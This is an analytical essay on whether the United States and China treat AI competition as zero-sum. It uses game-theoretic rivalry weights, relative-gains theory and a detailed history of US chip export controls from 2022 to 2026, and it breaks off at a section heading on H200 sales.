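# Do states behave as if AI competition is zero-sum? Measuring conduct since 2017

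## What zero-sum competition means and how behaviour can reveal it

Governments, above all those of the United States and China, have competed openly over artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2017. Politicians and company heads often call this competition a race that one side must win. US President Donald Trump declared in July 2025 that America had started the race and would win it (Babic and Wong, 2026, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*). This language implies that progress on one side is a loss to the other. A government that believed this would accept losses of its own to hold its rival back, and would turn down profitable trades that helped the rival more. Observers can check whether governments do so by examining export rules, published models, visa policies, joint research, technical standards and diplomatic agreements.

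### Zero-sum, mixed-motive and relative gains

The terms "zero-sum" and "mixed-motive" come from game theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines as the study of how agents' interacting choices produce outcomes that perhaps none of them intended. A situation is zero-sum when whatever one side gains the other loses, so no deal can benefit both. It is mixed-motive when some of the sides' interests conflict and others are shared.

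On a winter morning, two cafés on the same square compete for the same forty regulars. The competition is zero-sum because every customer one café gains is a customer the other loses. In summer, the owners consider funding a street market together. This situation is mixed-motive because the market would bring new visitors to both cafés, but each owner wants the stalls nearer their own door. An owner who expects to earn 3,000 euros from the market while her neighbour earns 5,000 will agree if she considers only her own income. She may refuse if she cares about relative gains (how much she gains compared with her neighbour), because the neighbour could use the extra 2,000 euros to outbid her for the empty shop next door.

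States also have reason to compare their gains with those of rivals, which could use theirs to build stronger armies. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about how much this comparison matters to states. Structural realists, who stress that no world government exists to enforce promises, think states care largely about relative gains, so they expect conflict. Neoliberal institutionalists think states look mainly at their own gains, so they expect more cooperation.

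*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay by a political scientist, argues that any good important enough to fight over is divisible, and that a division can only give one side more by giving the other less. On this view, India lost when it and China confirmed their existing border arrangements in 1993, because it accepted less than it wanted, and any goodwill that followed was a "dividend" outside the bargain. This is right about the border itself, but a government deciding whether to sign has to weigh the whole agreement, including the dividend, and the whole can leave both sides better off. Whether competition counts as zero-sum therefore depends on which gains and losses the analyst includes. In AI, competition for shares of the world chip market is zero-sum however states behave, because the shares always add up to 100 per cent, but fewer accidents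 with AI systems would be good for everyone.

### Why 2017 is the baseline

On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) calls seminal. According to China Daily's *Artificial intelligence plan* (2017), China aimed to catch up with the world's leading level by 2020, make major theoretical breakthroughs by 2025, and be one of the world's major centres of AI innovation by 2030. Six weeks later the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said in a "science lesson" opening the school year that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world", as reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017). According to *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018),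 the remark moved AI from the laboratories to the forefront of international politics.

Neither event proves a zero-sum outlook. A government can want to reach the frontier of a technology for its own sake, as it might want good railways, and it would fund its own laboratories whether or not it minded a rival's progress. But the two events mark when leadership in AI became a public aim of states, so observers can compare states' conduct from then on with their stated aims.

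### A weight for rivalry

A small model makes the comparison exact. Suppose a government is considering an act that would bring it a gain *v* and its rival a gain *w*, either of which may be negative. Let *s*, the rivalry weight, stand for how heavily the government counts its rival's gain as its own loss, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (zero-sum). The government then values the act at

*v* − *s*·*w*

and goes ahead if the result is above zero. At *s* = 0 the rival's fortunes drop out. At *s* = 1 a unit gained by the rival hurts as much as a unit lost at home, and only the difference between the two gains counts.

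The political scientist Joseph Grieco proposed much the same thing in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), a realist attack on the institutionalists. His formula for a state's utility is

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is the state's own payoff, *W* its partner's, and *k* a "coefficient of sensitivity to gaps in payoffs". Multiplying out gives *U* = (1 + *k*)*V* − *kW*. Dividing by 1 + *k*, a positive number, cannot turn a good act into a bad one or change the order in which the state ranks its options, and it leaves *V* − [*k*/(1 + *k*)]*W*. That is the expression above with *s* = *k*/(1 + *k*). A *k* of 0 gives *s* = 0, a *k* of 1 gives *s* = 0.5, and a *k* of 9 gives *s* = 0.9. The weight approaches 1 only as *k* grows without limit.

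Grieco held that *k* is above zero even between allies. Since any finite *k* gives a weight below 1, his formula describes states that always mind their partners' gains but are never fully zero-sum. This conflicts with his prose, where a state turns down an arrangement if it expects its partners to gain relatively more. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, showed the mismatch with an example. A state expects 25 units from an arrangement, its partner expects 60, and *k* is 0.7. The gap is 35, so *U* = 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, and the state cooperates although its partner gets more than twice as much. (In terms of the rivalry weight, *s* is about 0.412, and 25 − 0.412 × 60 is about 0.3, again just above zero.) Lieshout considered this a defect in the formula as an account of realism, but it is an advantage for measuring conduct because it allows concern about a rival to vary in degree.

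The prisoner's dilemma, the standard mixed-motive game in this literature, shows how the degree of rivalry changes the value of cooperating. In the version that *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* uses, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect, while a lone defector loses nothing and the other player loses 10. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. If the rivalry weight *s* applies to both players, joint cooperation is worth −1 + *s* to each and joint defection −5 + 5*s*, so the advantage of joint cooperation is 4(1 − *s*). This advantage falls from 4 when neither player minds the other's gains (*s* = 0) to 2 at *s* = 0.5 and 0 at *s* = 1, where the players no longer have a common interest and the game is zero-sum.

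### Three tests

Nobody can observe *s* directly, but observers can infer what an actor wants from what it chooses when choosing means giving something up. Economists call this method revealed preference.

Suppose a state bans the sale of some good to its rival, and the state loses *c* while the rival loses *d*. The ban is worth −*c* + *s*·*d* to the state, where *s* is the weight it puts on the rival's loss, so the ban is worthwhile only if *s* > *c*/*d*. A state that accepts a ban under which it loses nearly as much as its rival therefore probably has a strong sense of rivalry. A ban that barely hurts the state shows much less. If *c* is 0.1 and *d* is 5, the observer learns only that *s* exceeds 0.02. If *c* is larger than *d*, *s* would have to be above 1, which Grieco's formula doesn't allow, and the likelier explanation is that the government misjudged the losses or had some other purpose.

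**Sales.** Suppose a sale would bring the state *g* and its rival *h*. If *s* is the weight the state puts on its rival's gain, the sale is worth *g* − *s*·*h* to the state. The state therefore allows the sale only if *s* < *g*/*h*. Sales are informative when the rival gains more than the state, because even a state with *s* = 1 would allow a sale that brought it more than its rival.

Two states with *s* = 1 can never both accept the same deal. If their gains are *a* and *b*, one accepts only if *a* is greater than *b*, and the other only if *b* is greater than *a*. *Relative gain (international relations)*, an encyclopedia article, likewise concludes that states that care only about relative gains have no room to cooperate. If both states have the same weight below 1 and both stand to gain, each will accept as long as neither gains more than 1/*s* times as much as the other. At *s* = 0.5,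 one side may gain up to twice as much as the other; at 0.9, the limit is about 1.1 times. So if both sides willingly enter an agreement and expect a real gain from it, they can't both have *s* = 1, though one of them could.

The absence of an agreement is much weaker evidence. Babic and Wong compare AI to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts that the others will turn up goes after a rabbit, without wanting them to do worse. Two governments could likewise fail to cooperate out of mistrust alone, with *s* at zero for both.

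In an invented example, a state imposes a ban from which it loses 2 and its rival loses 5, and in the same period allows a sale from which it gains 3 and its rival gains 4. The ban implies *s* > 2/5 = 0.4 and the sale implies *s* < 3/4 = 0.75, so together they place *s* between 0.4 and 0.75. The table gives the value of each act to governments with different values of *s*.

| Rivalry weight *s* | Value of the ban (−2 + 5*s*) | Value of the sale (3 − 4*s*) | What the government does |
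|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | Sells, does not ban |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.8 | Sells, does not ban |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Does both |
| 0.8 | 2 | −0.2 | Bans, does not sell |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | Bans, does not sell |

Only a government with a value between 0.4 and 0.75 would both impose the ban and allow the sale, which corresponds to a *k* between two thirds and 3 in Grieco's terms. A purely self-interested state would not have imposed the ban, and a zero-sum one would have blocked the sale.

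Real cases are harder to interpret, partly because the relevant numbers are the ones the officials had in mind. If they expected the ban to harm the rival by 10 when the actual harm was 5, their choice implies only *s* > 0.2. Gains must also be measured against what would have happened otherwise. Lieshout similarly criticised Grieco for leaving out the status quo, since a state will accept an alliance from which its partner gains far more if the alternative is destruction. Likewise, a rival that can buy an equivalent product elsewhere gains little from any one seller, so *h* is small however impressive the product.

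Sometimes the two bounds will contradict each other. For example, a ban might imply a weight above 0.8 while a sale implies one below 0.5. Then either the estimates are wrong or the government does not apply one weight to everything. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) gives some theoretical reason to expect the second. It presents a simple game in which concern for relative gains follows from the constraints that states face, whereas earlier writers had attributed it to different preferences. On that view, *s* is not a fixed trait of a country and can differ between technologies and change with the security environment.

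### Rivalry or self-protection

All of this assumes that a rival's gain matters to a state only through *s*, which is often false. If a good would help the rival build weapons that could hit the state directly, a government might refuse to supply it even if it cared nothing for its own rank and wanted its rival to prosper.

Let *p* be the harm to itself that the state expects the ban to avert. The ban is now worth −*c* + *p* + *s*·*d*, and the lower bound falls from *c*/*d* to (*c* − *p*)/*d*. With the invented figures of *c* = 2 and *d* = 5, a *p* of 1 halves the bound to 0.2. At a *p* of 2 the bound is zero, and above that the ban is worthwhile even for a government with no rivalry. A restriction alone does not prove a zero-sum outlook, however much the state loses by it. Its likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other) may be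 close to 1, since a government that fears harm and one that wants its rival to lose would both have imposed it.

Inferences from sales are less vulnerable to this problem. If the sale in the example also exposes the seller to a danger worth 1, it is worth 3 − 1 − 4*s*, and the government's weight must be below 0.5 rather than 0.75. An observer who overlooks the danger therefore sets the upper limit too high, but the government's weight is still below it. Overlooking a benefit, however, can make the limit too low. Babic and Wong mention the leverage that the United States draws from other countries' dependence on its technology. If a government counts such leverage as an extra gain of 1, *g* rises from 3 to 4, the limit rises to 1, and the sale no longer excludes anything.

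Powell's argument suggests that self-protection and rivalry have a common root, since on his account states mind a rival's gains because of the dangers they face. The two motives still predict different conduct. A government protecting itself has reason to restrict only what could hurt it, and to relax if inspections or technical safeguards remove the danger. A government with a high rivalry weight has reason to restrict harmless civilian goods as well, and safeguards would change little because it objects to the rival's prosperity itself. The scope of a restriction, and what happens to it when the danger changes, are therefore better evidence of motive than its existence. The motives are hardest to distinguish when one side might eliminate the other. As *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* observes, the players are then no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because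 there may be no second round in which to reward or punish anyone.

### Who chose, and what it cost them

An indicator, meaning an observable behaviour that serves as evidence of how a state sees the competition, is only as strong as the behaviour's link to the state. Companies and individuals are responsible for much of the interaction between the American and Chinese AI industries. A chip maker that wants to sell to China is seeking revenue, which tells us little about its government's view. Officials reveal that view when they permit or forbid the sale, as when Trump announced in December 2025 that the chip company Nvidia could export its H200 processors to China, subject to a 25 per cent fee. OpenAI's exclusion of Chinese users from its GPT models, by contrast, was a company's decision. Babic and Wong attribute it to a belief held by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the United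 States should not cooperate with China. They offer no evidence for that motive, and even if they are right, Altman's belief does not show how the American government sees the competition.

Researchers are even further removed from the state. A researcher may move from Beijing to California for a salary, a supervisor or a spouse's job, so the move is not evidence of either government's *s*, though the visa rule that allowed it is some evidence. Inaction is harder to interpret. When a government does not stop a company from publishing a model, this suggests a low weight only if officials knew the release was coming and could easily have prevented it.

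The costs may also fall on someone other than the decision-maker. Exporters bear most of the cost of an export ban, and a minister who loses no votes over it may treat *c* as close to zero. An observer who uses the full national cost in the restriction test will then overestimate how zero-sum the minister is.

Statements require the least sacrifice of any conduct. A speech about winning the race takes nothing from the speaker and does the rival no measurable damage, so a politician with any value of *s* can give it, and may have voters or investors in mind when doing so. Putin's lesson to students in September 2017 is an example. His line about ruling the world was widely repeated, but according to AP's *Putin* (2017) he also told the students that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share its know-how. The speech can therefore be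 quoted to support either a zero-sum or a cooperative reading of Russia. Sharing the know-how would have been evidence, because Russia would have had to give something up.

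## Three readings of how states behave, and where they disagree

Analysts and officials interpret the record of AI competition in three main ways. On the zero-sum reading, states treat a rival's progress in AI as their own loss and act accordingly. On the selective reading, they restrict some things, trade in others and cooperate where interests meet. On the one-sided reading, the race is mainly an American story, which American companies promote and run. Some people who hold these views also take part in the competition, such as a senator who calls for victory over China. The senator is expressing a zero-sum outlook, while a political scientist who expects states to refuse deals is trying to explain that outlook.

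### The zero-sum reading

Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* sets out the general theory that states turn down deals that favour a rival, even when they share interests with that rival. On this theory, a chip sale that earns an American company billions of dollars is a bad deal for Washington if Chinese industry and the Chinese army gain more from the chips.

Many Americans who see the competition as zero-sum rely on a narrower argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people on most cognitive tasks. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), an investigation of industry lobbying, the view spread among American policymakers after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. If all of that is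 true, coming second is worth almost nothing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called for tighter export controls, warning that China could overtake America economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first.

The two arguments predict different conduct. A government that reasoned like Grieco's states would begrudge China almost any large gain. A government that feared losing a race to AGI might put a low rivalry weight on cars and medicines but still fight hard over the advanced chips that large models require.

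American officials began talking about maximum leads before ChatGPT was released. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that this was no longer enough. In advanced chips, he said, it had to keep as large a lead as possible. Taken literally, this implies a rivalry weight of 1, because a government that maximises its lead maximises *v* − *w*. The older policy was compatible with trade, since the rival could advance as long as America did too. The Biden administration acted on the speech the following month, when it restricted China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment at a cost to American exporters. But Sullivan was talking about particular technologies, and a government that wants the largest possible lead in chips can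 still welcome trade in other goods, such as soya beans.

Members of both parties in Congress talk about beating China in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz ("America has to beat China in the AI race") and the Democrat Maria Cantwell ("we want to win against China"). In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further and recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). None of this is strong evidence of rivalry, because a government that did not mind China's gains would also want faster American progress.

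In a debate at Johns Hopkins University reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Will Hurd, a former congressman and CIA officer, and Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, defended the policy of holding China back. They argued that chip controls can give America a real advantage. Gorman quoted the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who had said that the company's problem was never money but bans on advanced chips. This is good evidence that the controls hurt. It supports the zero-sum reading less than it seems to, because the more a control hurts China for each dollar America loses, the less rivalry is needed to justify it.

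### The selective reading

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, thinks the United States and China are competing in several domains, with no single finish line. His Foreign Affairs article *The Myth of the AI Race* (Kahl, 2026) lists them: the most advanced models, the chips and data centres that run them, influence over which technologies and standards other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not guarantee a lead in another. American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 per cent, but Chinese companies could win more of the world's users with cheaper models and put AI into more machines. Kahl expects an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each country leads in different parts of the field and the two have to manage shared risks.

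Kahl's main evidence about conduct is the US decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. He attributes it to a belief that "good enough" chips would earn revenue and spread American standards without endangering the American lead. He also thinks the sales are risky, since they could help Chinese companies spread their technology abroad. A government that saw every Chinese gain as an American loss would probably have blocked the sales because of that risk.

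Splitting a contest into parts does not make it less zero-sum, though. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, had earlier counted at least five separate races, including one to shape the global AI ecosystem. When a foreign ministry chooses between an American and a Chinese supplier, one side gains the contract that the other loses. Kahl also says that the American government mistakenly treats AI as a contest with one victor. His article therefore gives some support to the zero-sum reading of how Washington sees the competition, and only the H200 decision is evidence against it.

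Richard Gray and Michael Gary put more weight on mutual dependence in *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* (Gray and Gary, 2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. American investors have bet on frontier models, and Chinese policy favours applying AI across industry, but each country also uses what the other has. Gray and Gary cite a count of 286 Chinese companies listed on American stock exchanges, 48 of which had joined since January 2024. In the other direction, the American company Airbnb uses Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer service. They doubt that either country can finish the race without the other's capabilities.

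Companies made most of these choices, but Washington could have barred Chinese companies from US exchanges, and Beijing could have forbidden them to list there. Neither did, which is some evidence that both governments were selective, provided officials thought the listings mattered to AI.

Officials who favour this approach speak of "de-risking". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in March 2023 that Europe should de-risk its relations with China rather than decouple from it. Sullivan took up the phrase the following month and described American controls as narrow measures aimed at technology that could tilt the military balance. Supporters of both readings can therefore quote him. His two statements are compatible if America wants the largest possible lead in a few technologies and ordinary trade in the rest. The disagreement is then about how many technologies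 belong in the first group.

### When a rival's gains matter less

Theoretical work also supports the selective reading. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when more states are involved.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a state compares its own gain with the average gain of all other states and gives that average full weight (*s* = 1). A deal would bring it 10 and its partner 15. If there are only two states, the deal is worth 10 − 15 = −5 and the state refuses. If there are four, the other three gain 15, 0 and 0, an average of 5, so the deal is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and the state accepts. If it refuses and the partner makes the same deal with a third state, the others gain 15, 10 and 0, and the state that refused is left with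 about −8.3.

Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. One example is the stag hunt, to which Babic and Wong compare AI. Suppose each hunter gets 4 if both hunt the stag, 2 for hunting a rabbit, and nothing if left alone with the stag. If both have a rivalry weight of *s*, the joint hunt is worth 4(1 − *s*) to each, and leaving for a rabbit while the other waits is worth 2. A hunter who trusts the other therefore stays as long as *s* is below 0.5, whereas each player in a prisoner's dilemma is tempted to defect even when *s* is zero.

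Whether the result about numbers applies to AI depends on whom officials compare themselves with. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. The calculation above depends on the assumption that a state counts all the others equally. If American officials compare America only with China, the gains of France and Japan no longer matter and the two-state result applies again. Snidal conceded that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are central, which describes AI fairly well.

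Third countries also matter as customers. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI under Trump, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the resulting shift in priority from withholding chips to exporting the whole American "stack" of chips, data storage and models. This gives the United States a reason to sell widely, but competition for those customers is still close to zero-sum.

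In Powell's model of relative gains, the important constraint on states is how much they would lose by fighting. If they would lose so little that one might use an advantage to attack, a partner's gains are dangerous and cooperation collapses. The same state can let its partner gain more if war would bring losses too great to make it worth starting. Grieco replied that the model leaves out other reasons why states mind each other's gains.

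America and China both have nuclear weapons, so on Powell's account they should have plenty of room to cooperate unless AI reduces the harm an attacker would suffer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) summarises a dispute over whether it could. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could cancel out an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence impenetrable. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such methods, and others think that espionage would make any lead short-lived. Nobody can settle this today, but what officials believe matters more for explaining conduct than who is right. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* similarly distinguishes military from economic competition. It argues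 that hard controls on frontier AI make sense for a government preparing for a war fought with AI weapons, but that an economic contest is more like a race to secure oil.

### The one-sided reading

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, doubts that two sides are racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) quotes his chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction" at length. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost only people in the West promote the stronger versions of the race story. Many of them benefit from it through investment and looser regulation. He does think there is a race to AGI, but mostly among American companies.

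The case that China is not racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) rests on what its government has published and paid for. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, 2025) reports that most influential policy advisers in China do not think AGI is imminent, and that the government has focused on getting companies to adopt AI. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in AI+, China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy. China's five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore paths to general AI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state-led AGI project would probably require. Private spending is also much lower than in the United States. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion raised by the Chinese developer Zhipu with the $13 billion Microsoft alone invested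 in OpenAI.

The American half of the case is that technology companies and their investors spread the story of a race with China. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation in areas like facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a state bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the Trump administration's AI plan and invoked it in support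 of every proposal.

Transformer and Ó hÉigeartaigh are not independent sources. Transformer's investigation draws on a paper he co-wrote, and Rendall and colleagues rely on both that paper and his chapter. Transformer also discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which the article describes as one of the influences on Biden's policy. The public documents that the three sources cite, such as the Chinese plans and OpenAI's submission, are easy to check and are stronger evidence than the agreement among the three.

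A story can be true, and officials can believe it, even if companies profit from it. If lobbyists persuaded Washington that China's progress was America's loss, then American conduct really is zero-sum, and the one-sided reading only explains how it became so. Companies also used the goal of beating China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls, and Nvidia called them misguided. Lobbying explains the campaign against AI regulation better than it explains the controls of October 2022, which cost chip makers sales. Transformer, citing a WIRED report, traces those controls to a small group of officials with backgrounds in think tanks and government. *A Costly Illusion of Control* (Triolo 2025) describes how concern in 2021 and 2022 about misuse of advanced AI in general turned into concern about China in particular.

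There is good evidence that Beijing has not visibly organised a race to AGI, but it does not show that Beijing is indifferent to rank. A government can compete fiercely over chips, standards and factories without believing in AGI, and China's 2017 plan set out to lead the world in AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that rivalry is inevitable for now. Ó hÉigeartaigh had earlier written, in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018), that the race rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's goals for global leadership.

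Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view of China. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they take the repeated loosening of American chip rules as a sign that Washington has not consistently raced either. They worry that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep saying it already is. Foreign Affairs (2019) carried a similar warning that the perception of a race would push countries to deploy unsafe systems.

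### How much Beijing's silence proves

One objection to the one-sided reading is that China's leaders deliberate in secret. American companies buy advertisements and testify in public hearings, so a zero-sum outlook in Washington leaves a long public record, while the same outlook among China's top leaders might leave none. Its proponents partly concede this. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say it is unclear whether China's leaders see AGI as a desirable goal, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China is not obviously racing "at any rate in public".

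Some invented probabilities illustrate how much the concession matters. If China would stay publicly quiet about AGI with probability 0.9 when not racing and 0.6 when racing, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and its silence raises the probability that it is not racing from 50 to 60 per cent. Large data centres are harder to hide than a Politburo discussion, so the absence of any visible national pooling of computing power is stronger evidence. If the probability of seeing no pooling is 0.9 without a race and 0.3 with one, the likelihood ratio is 3. Treated as independent, the two pieces of evidence together raise the probability that China is not racing to about 82 per cent.

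American export controls complicate the second step, because China might want to race but lack the chips to do it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that raises the 0.3 to 0.6, the combined figure falls to about 69 per cent, which still favours the one-sided reading of China, but much less strongly than the phrase "dangerous fiction" implies.

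A few signs point in the other direction. Amadori and colleagues cite Bank of China's announcement of one trillion yuan for AI and robotics, and reports that the authorities had warned Chinese AI leaders against travelling to America. The funding is as consistent with ordinary industrial policy as with a race. The travel warning shows that officials consider some researchers' knowledge worth protecting, but a government would also protect it if it merely feared that America might detain the researchers.

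### The factual disputes

The three readings are consistent with each other on many individual events but differ on the purposes behind them and the patterns they form. The table lists the conduct expected under each one.

| Disputed fact | Zero-sum reading | Selective reading | One-sided reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| What export controls aim at | Slowing the rival in general, civilian industry included | Blocking military uses while other trade continues | American controls reflect domestic lobbying and fear of AGI; China's are mainly replies |
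| Why developers release models openly | To take users from the rival, until the releases help it more | Wide use benefits both sides, so governments allow most releases | Chinese releases serve economic development and goodwill abroad |
| Whether scientific ties are shrinking | Yes, in most fields | Mainly in sensitive fields | Yes, mostly because of American measures |
| Whether governments steer talent | Both try to keep researchers from the rival | They screen some researchers and welcome the rest | American restrictions and company hiring matter most |
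| Whether agreements bind | Neither side gives up anything important | Both keep narrow commitments on shared dangers | China would accept more than America offers |

Export controls are the most informative of these because governments impose them directly. Sullivan's two speeches point to different aims, and so do the policies of Biden and Trump. Biden's officials used chip controls to slow China down, while Trump's adviser Sacks preferred Chinese AI systems to run on American chips so that China would have less reason to make its own. Sacks could still give rivalry a high weight but have a different theory of what hurts China.

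Open models are harder to interpret because a single release can be both generous and competitive. Gray and Gary expect cheap Chinese models to secure markets in developing countries, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke expect Beijing to keep supporting open models because they bring China goodwill and outside developers. On both accounts, releases would continue while China is catching up, as they would if its motive were purely cooperative. If Chinese models took the lead and Beijing then closed them, that would be evidence against a purely cooperative motive. This is why the draft export catalogue that China issued in 2026 matters.

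In science and talent, governments clearly made some of the choices themselves. America has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, and the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note. But a fall in joint papers could come from changes in funding, or from Chinese laboratories no longer needing American partners, and neither would be evidence of rivalry.

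Agreements could provide the clearest evidence against the zero-sum reading. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligent system. They note that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. American signals in 2026 were mixed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Within days, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Transformer cites, the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. Governments can hold talks and issue summit statements without changing what they do, so the 2026 summits count against the zero-sum reading only if both governments then acted differently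 than they otherwise would have.

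## Export controls on chips and minerals

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the chips that train and run large AI models. China has restricted exports of minerals needed by makers of chips, cars and weapons since 2023. Both governments have also loosened their controls, and in 2026 China kept out chips that the United States had agreed to let it buy.

### How a chip control works

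A chip control specifies a product, the destinations that require a licence, and the users or uses that officials want to exclude. American rules define the product mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

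A company that wants to export a chip above the technical threshold applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department. BIS almost always refuses under a "presumption of denial", but under case-by-case review it can approve a sale and attach conditions. Officials can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the threshold. They can also base a rule on a customer's nationality, so that a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence if its customer's parent company is headquartered in China.

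The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips, so a ban on shipments from American ports would miss most of them. The foreign direct product rule closes this gap by extending American law to goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

### Thresholds and workarounds, 2022 to 2025

The rule of 7 October 2022 covered chips that reached 4,800 on an early version of the TPP measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange condition and added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. It also added a lower tier of restrictions, which began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density. Nvidia's next Chinese model,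 the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370.

In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo threatened to control any such redesign the next day, but the H20 stayed legal for more than a year. The chip was much weaker than the H100 at training models, but its fast memory made it good at running them. A government that wanted to deny China all progress in AI could have restricted the chip much sooner.

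On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in AI chips, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have extended licensing to the whole world. Eighteen allies would have been able to buy freely, while most other countries would each have faced a cap of about 790 million TPP up to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes protests by industry and American partners. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

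The ban on the H20 was the shortest. In April 2025 officials told Nvidia that the chip now needed a licence, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could not use. Officials reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from sales of such chips to China.

| Date | Measure | Threshold or scale |
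|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on AI chips | Performance of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s |
| October 2023 | Density test replaces link test | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 at high density |
| December 2024 | Controls on memory and chip-making equipment | 140 more organisations on the Entity List |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule, abandoned in May 2025 | About 50,000 H100s for most countries |
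| April to July 2025 | H20 ban and its reversal | TPP of about 2,370 |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | H200 sales for a 25 per cent fee | TPP below 21,000 |
| November 2026 | Rule on remote access | 12 million TPP in one data centre |

### Washington agrees to sell the H200

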